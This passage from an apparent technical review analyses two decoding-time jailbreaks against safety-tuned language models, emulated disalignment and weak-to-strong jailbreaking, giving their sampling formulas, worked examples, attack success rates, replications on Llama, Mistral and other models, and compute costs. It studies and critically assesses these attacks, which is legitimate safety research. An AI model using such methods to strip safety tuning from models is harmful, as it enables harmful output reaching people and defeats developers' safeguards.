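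The damage also accumulates, because after one junk token both models are continuing text unlike most of their training data. Reversing the tuning counteracts learned behaviors such as stopping when an answer is complete, so it may make rambling and repetition more likely. A judge is unlikely to flag the resulting text as harmful, so the harmful rate falls.

### From whole responses to single tokens

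The derivation is exact for whole responses, but it requires a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. Like emulated fine-tuning, ED therefore approximates the result by applying the formula to one token at a time and dividing by a sum over the vocabulary.

The shortcut leaves out what might happen later in the response. To sample from the exact distribution one token at a time, a program would have to give each possible next token v the weight

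[base(v)^(1+α) / aligned(v)^α] × F(v)

where

F(v) = Σ base(c)^(1+α) / aligned(c)^α

Here c runs over every continuation after v, and all the probabilities are conditional on the preceding text. ED keeps the part in brackets and drops F(v).

The dropped factor measures how much the two models disagree about the rest of the response. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures of the gap between two distributions. Each member has an order, and KL divergence is the limiting case as the order approaches 1. For order 1 + α, the divergence of the base model from the aligned model is

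D = (1/α) ln Σ base^(1+α) / aligned^α

so F(v) = exp(αD), where D compares the two models' continuations after v. If the models agree completely about what follows, D is zero and F(v) is 1. Otherwise F(v) is greater than 1. The total of 8.657 in the four-token example is the same kind of quantity, with D equal to about 2.16.

Suppose, for example, a response starts with either "Thanks" or "Well", and both models give each word a probability of 0.5. After "Thanks", both models always continue with the same harmless remark. After "Well", the base model gives a harmful answer half the time and refuses half the time, while the aligned model gives one 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time. At α = 1, F is 1 after "Thanks" and 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9, or about 2.78, after "Well".

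| Response | Base model | Aligned model | Exact formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks", then the remark | 50% | 50% | 26.5% | 50% |
| "Well", then the answer | 25% | 5% | 66.2% | 45% |
| "Well", then the refusal | 25% | 45% | 7.4% | 5% |

Applied token by token, the formula doesn't favor either opening, because the two models give the first word the same probabilities. The exact formula favors "Well", since only that opening can lead to the harmful answer. After "Well", both versions produce the harmful answer 90% of the time. But the token-by-token shortcut produces "Well" too rarely, which lowers the probability of a harmful response from 66% to 45%.

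Suppose that the models assign different probabilities to "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word, but identical probabilities to everything that follows either word. F is then 1 for both words, so the token-by-token version is exact.

### How large the error can be

Most research on this kind of error concerns a simpler problem called power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to some power to favor likely responses. Power sampling is a special case of the ED formula, because if the second model gave the same probability to every response of a fixed length, dividing by it would change nothing, leaving only base^(1+α). Applying the power to each token separately instead is the same as lowering the temperature.

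Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that reweighting complete responses and reweighting token by token generally give different results. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Another has a probability of 0.6, split equally among four continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 0.15. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses gives the first opening 0.16 and the second 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, so the first is chosen 64% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the first is chosen only 31% of the time. The token-by-token version favors an opening that leads to many less probable responses over one that leads to a single more probable response.

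Later work describes the missing factor more precisely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that this factor depends on the expected likelihood of the completions after each token, and that the two versions coincide at the final token, when nothing remains to be written. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) calls the sum over continuations the "powered continuation mass", the counterpart of F. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two versions agree for whole responses only if the totals used at each step multiply to the same number for every response. F therefore matters only insofar as it differs between candidate tokens, because a value shared by all of them cancels, however large it is.

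Small differences can add up over a long response. Suppose the divergence between the models is 0.02 higher per token after one opening than after another, for 100 tokens. At α = 1, the exact formula would multiply the first opening's probability relative to the second by an additional factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, which the shortcut omits.

An experiment in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a token-level shortcut can fail. The researchers gave GPT-2, a small early language model, one prompt about a favorite physicist and one about a favorite author, then multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token favored vague phrases such as "a great guy", because their first words were likely under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of complete responses gave more weight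 to "Carl Sagan". The researchers also scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response scores but only 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. ED divides by one of the distributions instead of multiplying by it, so these figures do not apply to it, but they show that the token-level error is not always small.

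Programs that restrict a model to a required format have a related problem. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks only whether each next token is allowed. The model may keep opening brackets, each of them valid, and run out of space before closing them.

More accurate methods exist, but they need much more computation. Karan and Du's method repeatedly regenerates part of a response and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability of the whole response. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that samplers of this kind still fail to reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation. This helps explain why the token-level shortcut remains common.

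### What theory guarantees for ED

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and describe its error as "loosely bounded", citing a result from robotics. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues trained one robot-arm controller to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle, then averaged the values that the two controllers gave to each action. With the obstacle in place, the stacking controller alone succeeded in three of ten trials, and the combined controller in all ten. The researchers also proved a bound on how much worse such a combination can be than a controller trained for both tasks together. The bound depends on the Rényi divergence between the two controllers, and they call it "likely quite loose".

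This proof covers an equal average of two controllers. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derived an exact correction for any weighted average, with weights between 0 and 1. ED gives the base model a weight of 1 + α and the aligned model a weight of −α, so it falls outside both results as stated. These weights also reverse the direction of the error. For an average, the missing factor is at most 1, so the shortcut overrates choices that the two controllers will later disagree about, whereas for ED the factor is at least 1, so the shortcut underrates them, as it did with "Well" in the example. ED's factor grows without bound as the aligned model's probability of some continuation approaches zero.

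The evidence on real models is harder to interpret. In the controlled experiment, ED did much worse than direct training for harmfulness on the most strongly tuned aligned models, where it tended to produce brief responses. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-level shortcut is the cause. The mathematics partly supports this, because stronger tuning increases the log-ratios and can therefore increase the differences in F. But larger log-ratios also strengthen the push at the same α, so over-optimization could cause the same failure. A smaller α still worked on these models, which fits either explanation because reducing α shrinks both the push and the missing factor.

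The error should be small when the two models disagree mainly about the first few tokens and predict nearly the same text after that. F is then close to 1 for every opening, and ED correctly makes the choice that decides the response. Research on shallow alignment suggests that much safety tuning has roughly this effect. The approximation should be less accurate when tuning also changes later parts of the response, particularly if the amount of later disagreement depends on how the response begins.

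## Harmful output measured in four model families

Zhou and colleagues tested ED on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, and Alpaca with Beaver. In all four, ED produced harmful text more often than the base model alone. The experiments date from early 2024, and the models are now several generations old.

### The 2024 experiments

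The queries came from three public collections: Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, ToxicChat (messages that real users sent to a chatbot) and the texts OpenAI uses to evaluate its moderation tool. Zhou and colleagues randomly selected 200 safe and 200 harmful queries from each, or 1,200 in total. They ran each method five times on every query, with different random seeds and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

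Two automatic judges classified each response as harmful or not. OpenAI's moderation tool uses only the response. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, also uses the query, so it is less likely to flag a stock reply that has nothing to do with the question. Each method has 48 harmful rates, one for each combination of the four families, three collections, two kinds of query and two judges.

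The most important comparison is with the base model alone. In both this baseline and ED, the base model had a system prompt telling it to be malicious, so the baseline is ED with α set to zero. The aligned model kept its usual prompt. Aligned models given the malicious prompt produced harmful output less often than base models did, with average harmful rates of 2.1% to 11.1%. The table gives the average over all 12 cells in each family.

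| Family | Base model alone (%) | ED (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 57.6 | 2.1 |

Averaged over the four families, ED raised the harmful rate from 20.9% to 38.4%, a factor of 1.8. The claim in the paper's abstract that ED "doubles the harmfulness of pre-trained models" is true only of Alpaca.

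The differences between families are hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues used a much larger contrast strength for Alpaca than for the others. They reasoned that Alpaca's base model had already learned to follow instructions and could tolerate a higher strength. They chose all the strengths by trial and error early in the project, using fewer than 50 queries of their own, and did not adjust them on the test queries. Better-chosen strengths might have produced higher rates of harmful output.

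ED had the highest harmful rate of any method in 43 of the 48 cells. These were all 24 cells that Llama Guard evaluated and 19 of the 24 that OpenAI's tool evaluated. The other five cells are all on harmful queries, where OpenAI's tool had no access to the user's query. In one of them, Mistral-Instruct with the malicious prompt had a higher harmful rate than ED. In the other four, two each for Llama-1 and Alpaca, a control that uses no aligned model had a higher harmful rate than ED.

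The abstract also says that ED won "by a large margin", which is true of most cells but not all. ED's narrowest win was 18.7% against 18.4%, and its narrowest loss was 35.6% against 36.6%. With only 200 queries per cell, results this close are effectively ties.

### Safe and harmful queries

The averages above combine answers to harmful requests and innocent questions, but ED had a larger effect on answers to the innocent questions. The table averages the published harmful rates over the three collections and two judges. It also includes the control without an aligned model, which the next subsection explains.

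| Family | Safe queries: base alone (%) | Safe: control (%) | Safe: ED (%) | Harmful queries: base alone (%) | Harmful: control (%) | Harmful: ED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama-2 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 45.8 |
| Mistral | 3.5 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| Alpaca | 12.8 | 36.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 62.2 |

ED multiplied the base model's harmful rate by 2.7 to 4.6 on safe queries, but by only 1.3 to 1.5 on harmful queries. The increase in percentage points was also larger on safe queries in every family. The smaller increase on harmful queries is the relevant one if the concern is a user who wants help with something harmful.

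The size of the effect on harmful queries also differs between the two judges. Harmful rates rose by 14 to 26 percentage points according to Llama Guard and by 7 to 15 according to OpenAI's tool.

The theory behind ED does not predict harmful answers to safe queries. For an innocent question, the reward that tuning maximized is mostly about helpfulness, so reversing it should mainly make the answer less useful. Zhou and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to the malicious system prompt, which often leads the base model to open with something hostile. Both models then have to continue a text that is already harmful, so the query is in effect a harmful one, and ED pushes further in the same direction. In one example that fits this account, a question about a Thanksgiving tradition led to a hateful tirade. A judge is right to flag such a response, but the response gives no practical help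 to someone planning a crime.

### What the aligned model contributes

ED could produce more harmful text because the aligned model's safety tuning supplies useful information, as the theory says, or because any contrast between a hostile and a friendly source of text has a similar effect. To separate these explanations, Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which the base model plays both roles. One copy gets the malicious system prompt, and the other, which replaces the aligned model, gets a prompt telling it to be helpful and harmless. The ED formula then combines their probabilities as usual. They took the idea from context-aware decoding, which contrasts one model's outputs under different prompts.

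The control raised the average harmful rate to 26.4% for Llama-1, 28.0% for Llama-2, 16.9% for Mistral and 47.5% for Alpaca. These increases over the base model are about a seventh of ED's for Mistral, roughly half for the two Llama families and two-thirds for Alpaca. The aligned model therefore contributes to the effect in every family, but an attacker can get a large part of it without an aligned model in every family except Mistral.

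The aligned model contributes even less on harmful queries, where ED's harmful rate was 3 to 8 percentage points above the control's, compared with 8 to 17 points on safe queries. For Alpaca, the control alone produced more than four-fifths of ED's increase in harmful rate on harmful queries.

A short friendly prompt may be a poor substitute for safety tuning, which would make the control too weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore added five example questions with safe answers, written by GPT-4, to the friendly copy's prompt. The examples improved the control only slightly, and its output remained far less harmful than ED's. They ran this test on three families, excluding Alpaca because it doesn't support prompts with several examples.

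With five harmful questions and harmful answers added to its prompt, the base model alone was about as harmful as ED without those examples. An attacker who has only a base model and a well-made prompt can therefore roughly match ordinary ED. Giving ED the same examples made it more harmful than either technique alone.

This comparison is not fully independent of ED. The harmful answers in the examples were ED outputs from the Llama-2 pair, so the prompted base model was imitating ED. The example questions came from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, which is also one of the three test collections, so some test questions were of a kind the model had already seen in its prompt.

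*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that examples in the prompt can make base models much more useful for harmful purposes without ED. The team wrote its own examples and tested five base models on 240 harmful questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. With the examples, Llama-2 7B's rating for obeying the request rose from 3.93 to 4.44, and its rating for technical detail rose from 2.18 to 3.52. A Llama-2-chat 7B model that the team had fine-tuned on harmful data scored 3.92 for obeying the request and 2.85 for technical detail. The base model could already answer many of these questions, and the examples mainly made its answers more detailed.

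In the same experiments, when the prompt contained a standard set of friendly examples, Llama-2 7B's rating for obeying harmful requests fell to 2.52, and Llama-2 70B's fell from 3.55 to 1.22. A large base model can evidently imitate a safe assistant quite well, so the friendly prompt in Zhou and colleagues' control might replace the aligned model more successfully at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, the only size for which they report control results.

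### Mixed pairs and larger models

Zhou and colleagues also paired every base model with every aligned model from the three families that share a vocabulary, using the same contrast strength for all nine pairs. The table gives harmful rates averaged over all three collections, both kinds of query and both judges.

| Base model | Alone (%) | With Vicuna (%) | With Llama-2-chat (%) | With Beaver (%) |
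|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 31.8 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 |

Every combination produced more harmful output than the base model alone. For Llama-2 and Alpaca, the attack worked best with the aligned model from the same family, but for Llama-1 it worked slightly better with Llama-2-chat than with Vicuna, the aligned model from its own family. The attack evidently does not require the aligned model to be built from the base model, even though its derivation assumes this.

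The attack worked poorly when it contrasted Beaver with either of the two Llama base models. With Llama-1, the harmful rate fell from 16.2% to 14.6% by OpenAI's tool but rose from 22.8% to 34.8% by Llama Guard. A likely reason is that subtracting Beaver from a base model reverses both the safety tuning and Alpaca's instruction tuning, whereas subtracting it from Alpaca reverses mainly the safety tuning.

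The results also depend on contrast strength. The Llama-2 pair reached 42.2% in this table, compared with 37.0% in the main experiment, and almost exactly doubled the base model's harmful rate. The Alpaca pair reached 47.0%, compared with 57.6%, and fell short of doubling it. Whether ED doubles the harmful rate can therefore depend on this setting, even for the same pair.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack on the Llama-2 pairs with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying a range of contrast strengths. The harmful rate rose and fell as it had for the 7-billion-parameter pair, so greater size did not protect the models. But all of these pairs come from one developer and one generation of models, so they don't show how ED's effect changes with newer training methods.

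### Do safer models become more harmful when reversed?

The ED paper, subtitled "Safety Alignment for Large Language Models May Backfire!", argues that the more effort goes into making a model safe, the more potential for harm there is if someone reverses the result. The public model pairs can't settle this, because they differ in base model, training data and tuning method as well as safety. The mixed pairs offer only weak evidence for it. Llama-2-chat, which had explicit safety training, produced slightly more harm than Vicuna with all three base models, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

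For a better test, Zhou and colleagues trained a set of models that differed only in the strength of their safety tuning. They first fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in the Helpful-Harmless dataset. From this starting model, they used DPO on the dataset's preferences to train seven aligned models, with training strengths (1/β) of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A higher 1/β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the resulting model safer.

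They then made harmful models in two ways. The first, which they call direct disalignment, was to train seven more models with the sign of the reward reversed. In DPO, this amounts to swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The second was to apply ED to each aligned model at five contrast strengths from 1/4 to 4. A reward model trained on the same preference data scored the responses to harmful queries, giving more harmful responses lower scores.

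Except at the strongest training settings, the safer an aligned model was, the more harmful ED's output became. Values of α above 1 strengthened this effect. ED's output was also more harmful on average than direct disalignment's over this range, even at α = 1.

That last result is surprising because, in theory, both methods have the same target at α = 1 and ED only approximates it, so direct training should do at least as well. Since it did worse, direct training probably fell short of its optimum, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

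At the strongest setting, ED failed. The aligned models were at their safest, but ED's output was much less harmful than that of direct disalignment, and raising α made the gap wider. The scores that Zhou and colleagues publish for one query, from a user who wants to know how to start a gang, follow the same pattern:

| Training strength (1/β) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
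| ED at α = 1 | 1.31 | 0.66 | −1.99 | −1.83 | −2.97 | −3.75 | −1.44 |
| Direct disalignment | −0.35 | −1.54 | −1.53 | −2.45 | −3.17 | −3.00 | −3.45 |

ED's score falls almost steadily until a strength of 4, then rises at 8, where ED replied with only a short question. Each score comes from a single response, so the scores are noisy. For this query, ED was more harmful than direct disalignment at only two of the seven strengths, although it was more harmful on average over all queries.

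The backfire claim, that safer models become more harmful under attack, applies when the attacker keeps α fixed. But stronger tuning and a larger α are interchangeable in the ideal case, so an attacker with a weakly tuned model could, in theory, reach the same distribution by raising α.

Zhou and colleagues' examples are consistent with this. At a training strength of 1, responses to one query kept getting more harmful as α rose to 4, with no sign of nonsense. Stronger safety tuning may therefore reduce the α an attacker needs without making worse output possible. It could still help the attacker in practice, because the log-ratio of a weakly tuned model probably contains relatively more noise, which a large α would amplify.

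The evidence for backfire is also narrow. It comes from one preference dataset and one training method, and the reward model that scored the responses was trained on the same data as the aligned models. The experiment shows that ED can reverse a known reward in a controlled setting, but not that making a chat model safer before release increases the harm people can actually do with it.

West and Aydin (2024) make a similar argument about attacks in general in *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They say that training a model to distinguish good from bad more sharply also makes it easier to flip the model's behavior from one to the other without changing anything else. One of their examples is an attack on activations. If good and bad responses correspond to clearly separated internal states, an attacker can move the model between them by adding a fixed vector. The paper is an opinion article and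 contains no experiments.

Fine-tuning experiments provide support. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the more deeply a model had been aligned, the faster it returned to its pre-training behavior when they fine-tuned it in the opposite direction. They call this "rebound" and argue that because pre-training uses far more text than alignment, further training weakens the effects of alignment much faster than those of pre-training. But a rebounding model returns to its base model's behavior, while the backfire claim is about going beyond it.

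More recently, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code to see whether they would misbehave in unrelated ways. Only two did so consistently. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60, and the relationship remained after controlling for model size. Part of it could arise simply because a well-aligned model has more alignment to lose. The study used fine-tuning, so it too does not test the claim about ED.

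### Replications on newer models

Independent replications of ED are scarce. The main one is in *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025), which compares ED with a new attack. *JULI* used the settings in ED's published code and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4o mini scored the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Aligned model | AdvBench: no attack | AdvBench: ED | MaliciousInstruct: no attack | MaliciousInstruct: ED |
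|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.04 | 2.96 | 1.19 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3 3B | 1.21 | 4.22 | 1.31 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.40 | 4.10 | 1.31 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers | 1.40 | 4.28 | 1.16 | 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.04 | 1.26 | 2.01 | 1.25 |

ED worked on all four Llama models. It scored higher on the Llama-3 models than on Llama-2, except for the 8B model with circuit breakers on MaliciousInstruct.

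Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful output. They stopped most of the other attacks in the comparison but not ED, probably because ED takes its text mainly from the base model, which has no such defence.

Wang, Hu and Wagner also used a stricter 0-to-5 score that gives more weight to how informative a response is. On AdvBench, ED averaged 3.02 for Llama-3 8B and 1.84 for Llama-2 7B. A score of 3 means the response satisfies the request but is too simple or incomplete to be likely to have severe consequences.

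Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with many harmful requests without an attack, and ED made its responses less harmful on both collections. Wang, Hu and Wagner don't explain this result. They used the code's default settings, so the contrast strength may have been wrong for this model. Alternatively, the difference between Qwen's base and aligned versions may contain little usable safety signal. Results from one small model aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

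The replication also omits the comparison that matters most for the original claim, between ED and a base model with a malicious prompt. Its "no attack" figures come from the aligned models, so they show only that ED gets past safety tuning. For Llama-3, the base model alone might account for much of the effect.

There appears to be no published test of ED on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work, *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026), attacked Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b with a related method that combines three models. The claim that an aligned model can make its base model more harmful than prompting alone can therefore still rests on results from the four model families that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024.

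## Steering a large aligned model with a smaller pair

ED runs both the base model and the aligned model at full size, so attacking a model with 70 billion parameters requires two models of that size, and the developer must have released both. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, described by Zhao and colleagues, needs only the aligned model at full size and steers it using the difference between the predictions of two smaller models.

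### The formula

The attack uses three models with the same vocabulary: the large aligned model that the attacker wants to steer, a small aligned model and a small unsafe model. At each step, all three process the prompt and the partial response. The program then samples the next token from

large safe × (small unsafe / small safe)^γ

divided by its total over the vocabulary. The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the small unsafe model favors more than the small safe one does, and the multiplier γ sets how much this counts. In logits, the program adds γ times the difference between the two small models to the large model's scores. Liu and colleagues used the same arithmetic in proxy-tuning, but to make a large base model behave as if tuned.

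In the earlier example, a response can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". Suppose the large aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 2% (odds of 1 to 49), the small aligned model gives it 10% (1 to 9), and the small unsafe model, a base model, gives it 50% (1 to 1). The small unsafe model's odds are then nine times those of the small aligned model. At γ = 1, the attack also multiplies the large model's odds by nine, to 9 to 49, so the probability of "Sure" rises only to 15.5%.

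A small model fine-tuned to comply might give "Sure" a probability of 99%. Its odds of "Sure" are then 891 times those of the small aligned model, and the same formula raises the large model's probability of "Sure" to 94.8%. An attacker with only the base model could raise γ instead. Setting γ to 2 squares the factor of nine to 81 and raises the probability to 62.3%, but a larger γ also amplifies any noise in the ratio.

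### How the formula relates to ED

Suppose the attacker replaces the small pair with the large model's own base and aligned versions. The formula becomes

aligned × (base / aligned)^γ = base^γ × aligned^(1−γ)

This gives the aligned model at γ = 0 and the base model at γ = 1, where the aligned model's probabilities cancel. Setting γ = 1 + α gives base^(1+α) / aligned^α, which is the ED formula. Both attacks therefore move along the line described earlier, with λ = 1 − γ, but γ measures distance from the aligned model and α measures distance from the base model. Zhao and colleagues used γ = 1.5 for their main results, which would correspond to α = 0.5.

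In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the base model also had a hostile system prompt, so the two formulas match only if the unsafe model in the weak-to-strong attack has the same prompt.

Using a smaller pair approximates contrasting the large model with its own base. The approximation is accurate if safety tuning changed the small model's probabilities in the same way as the large model's. In that case, γ = 1 recovers the large base model's probabilities, even if the developer never released that model. Withholding a large base model therefore gives less protection when a small pair from the same family is public.

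Zhao and colleagues made their unsafe Llama-2 model by training the small chat model further on harmful answers, so the ratio captures the effect of that training. By the logic of emulated fine-tuning, the result at γ = 1 approximates the large chat model after the same harmful training. When the small unsafe model is a base model instead, the method reverses safety tuning, as ED does.

### With and without training

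Zhao and colleagues tested both variants on Llama-2-chat models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 7-billion-parameter helpers. The requests came from AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, which has 100. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrases from a set list of refusals. GPT-4 also rated the harmfulness of a random 30% of responses on a scale of 1 to 5.

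| Target | Small unsafe model | AdvBench: ASR (%) | AdvBench: GPT-4 rating | MaliciousInstruct: ASR (%) | MaliciousInstruct: GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | No attack | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2 13B | Base model | 39.8 | 3.44 | 37.0 | 3.24 |
| Llama-2 13B | Fine-tuned | 99.4 | 3.84 | 99.0 | 4.09 |
| Llama-2 70B | No attack | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2 70B | Base model | 35.7 | 3.36 | 35.0 | 3.64 |
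| Llama-2 70B | Fine-tuned | 99.2 | 4.07 | 100.0 | 4.22 |

The success rates above 99% in the paper's abstract come from the fine-tuned variant. The training-free variant, which is more similar to ED, succeeded in 35% to 40% of cases. That is still a large change for models that had refused almost everything. It is also roughly what one might expect from a method meant to recover a base model's behavior, since base models refuse many harmful requests.

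The two measures of harm in the training-free results are hard to reconcile. If the 60.2% of responses that failed on AdvBench at 13B were all plain refusals rated 1, the average rating could not exceed 2.6, even if every other response were rated 5, yet the published average is 3.44. Some harmful answers may have matched the refusal phrase list, in which case the 39.8% success rate is an underestimate. But the ratings may also be wrong, because the paper reports averages as low as 0.31 for some prompt attacks, on a scale that starts at 1.

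A simpler training-free attack searches for sampling settings under which the model complies. Choosing the best of 20 temperatures for each request gave an ASR of 80.3% on AdvBench for the 70B model, more than twice that of weak-to-strong jailbreaking with a base model. However, GPT-4 rated those responses at only 1.75 on average. The search reportedly fails when the model has its safety system prompt, whereas the fine-tuned weak-to-strong variant still succeeded 96.5% to 100% of the time with that prompt.

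For the fine-tuned variant, Zhao and colleagues trained each small model on 100 harmful examples, none from the test sets. The unsafe 7B Llama-2 model alone had an ASR of 96.5% on AdvBench, so an attacker who only wanted compliance would gain little by adding a larger model. The main gain was in the rating, which rose from 3.47 for the small model alone to 3.84 with the 13B target and 4.07 with the 70B target.

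Steering the 13B model also worked slightly better than fine-tuning it on the same kind of data. On AdvBench, the attack had an ASR of 99.4%, compared with 93.7% for direct fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a γ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the small models. In their tests, both ASR and harm scores rose with γ. ASR alone would not show whether a high γ was damaging the text, because a nonsensical reply contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a success.

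### Results in other model families

The attack also reached an ASR of at least 99% on the chat models Vicuna, InternLM and Baichuan2. These results are weaker evidence that the attack works than those for Llama-2, because these three models already complied with most harmful requests without it. The table gives results on AdvBench with fine-tuned small models.

| Target | ASR without attack (%) | ASR with attack (%) | GPT-4 rating without attack | GPT-4 rating with attack |
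|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 1.3 | 99.4 | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.2 | 99.2 | 1.00 | 4.07 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 2.39 | 4.21 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 3.12 | 4.23 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 3.37 | 4.54 |

Without the attack, InternLM already complied with 92.1% of requests on AdvBench and 97% on MaliciousInstruct, so its compliance rate had little room to rise. The harmfulness ratings are more informative for InternLM and Baichuan2. They rose by 1.17 and 1.82 respectively, so the attack made the models' answers more harmful even where they had not been refusing. Both models also scored higher than their small unsafe models (3.87 and 3.51).

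The baseline ASR matters in the language tests too. Zhao and colleagues translated 200 questions into Chinese and French and asked Llama-2 13B to answer them. Without an attack, the ASR was already 78.5% in Chinese and 38.0% in French. The attack raised it to 94.5% and 95.0%, although the small unsafe model had not been specially fine-tuned for either language.

The clearest evidence outside the two main test sets comes from SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench, which cover a wider range of harmful requests. The attack raised Llama-2 13B's attack success rate (ASR) from 13.9% to 96.5% on SALAD-Bench and from 12.8% to 96.2% on SORRY-Bench. In a smaller test on a newer model, an unsafe Llama-3 8B model steered Llama-3 70B to an ASR above 95% on MaliciousInstruct. The paper doesn't report Llama-3 70B's ASR without the attack.

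### The cost of running three models

A 7-billion-parameter model takes about a tenth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, so running two of them alongside it adds about 20% to the computation for each response. ED would add about 100%, because it runs a second model of the same size. The saving shrinks as the models get closer in size. With a 13B model, adding two 7B models more than doubles the computation, so the attack takes slightly more than ED would.

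Zhao and colleagues also tried a much smaller helper with 1.3 billion parameters, made by pruning Llama-2 7B. Running two models of this size adds only 3.7% to the computation for a 70B target. With the helper fine-tuned in the usual way, the attack reached an ASR of 74.0% on AdvBench. A model with less than a fiftieth of the target's parameters can still undo most of the target's refusals, though less reliably than a 7B model.

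The attacker must still have enough memory for the large model and both small ones. The fine-tuned variant also requires training the small model once, after which the attacker can use it for any number of requests.

### Whether the large model writes its own answer

The formula gives some reason to expect the large model to add its own capabilities to the answer rather than merely repeat what the small unsafe model would have written. As a response gets longer, the two small models' next-token probabilities tend to become more similar, so their ratio approaches 1 and the large model's own probabilities increasingly determine the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the small pair as guiding the start of an answer that the large model then completes. Forcing the first word is a cruder form of guidance. In earlier work that they cite, making Llama-2 begin with "Sure" succeeded only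 33% of the time.

To test whether the attacked models were copying the unsafe 7B model, they compared the models' responses. The BLEU score, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, was between 0.16 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that translators usually regard a score above 0.3 as good, and conclude that the large models were not simply copying.

The low BLEU scores rule out word-for-word copying, but two texts can give the same information in different words. Scores for similarity in meaning were much higher, from 0.79 to 0.87. These are also hard to interpret, since any two answers to the same question will be similar, and the paper gives no baseline, such as the similarity between two separate answers from the small model.

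The higher GPT-4 ratings are better evidence that the large model contributes something. In one example, the small model's answer about a financial crime was mostly general statements, and the 70B model's answer was more specific. But the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human raters' scores was only 0.47 on a set of 100 responses. Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a mathematics test, in which the attacked model solved more competition problems than its small helper.

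### Safety tuning as miscalibration

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking began as a heuristic. In February 2026, Lu and colleagues offered a theoretical justification for it. They treat a language model as a forecaster of the next token. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

In the theory, every context has two possible outcomes: the token that would have come next before safety tuning, and the token that comes next after it. These are usually the same for a question about the capital of France, but often differ for a dangerous request. An attacker wants to predict the first outcome, and the aligned model is miscalibrated for that purpose because tuning has shifted its probabilities toward refusal. Lu and colleagues present this as a convenient way to model safety tuning, without claiming that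 tuning actually works this way.

They make two assumptions about the small models:

- The small unsafe model is calibrated to the outcome before safety tuning. Across all the contexts in which it gives a particular set of probabilities, the tokens occur with those frequencies.
- The small safe model gives the average of the large aligned model's predictions across those same contexts.

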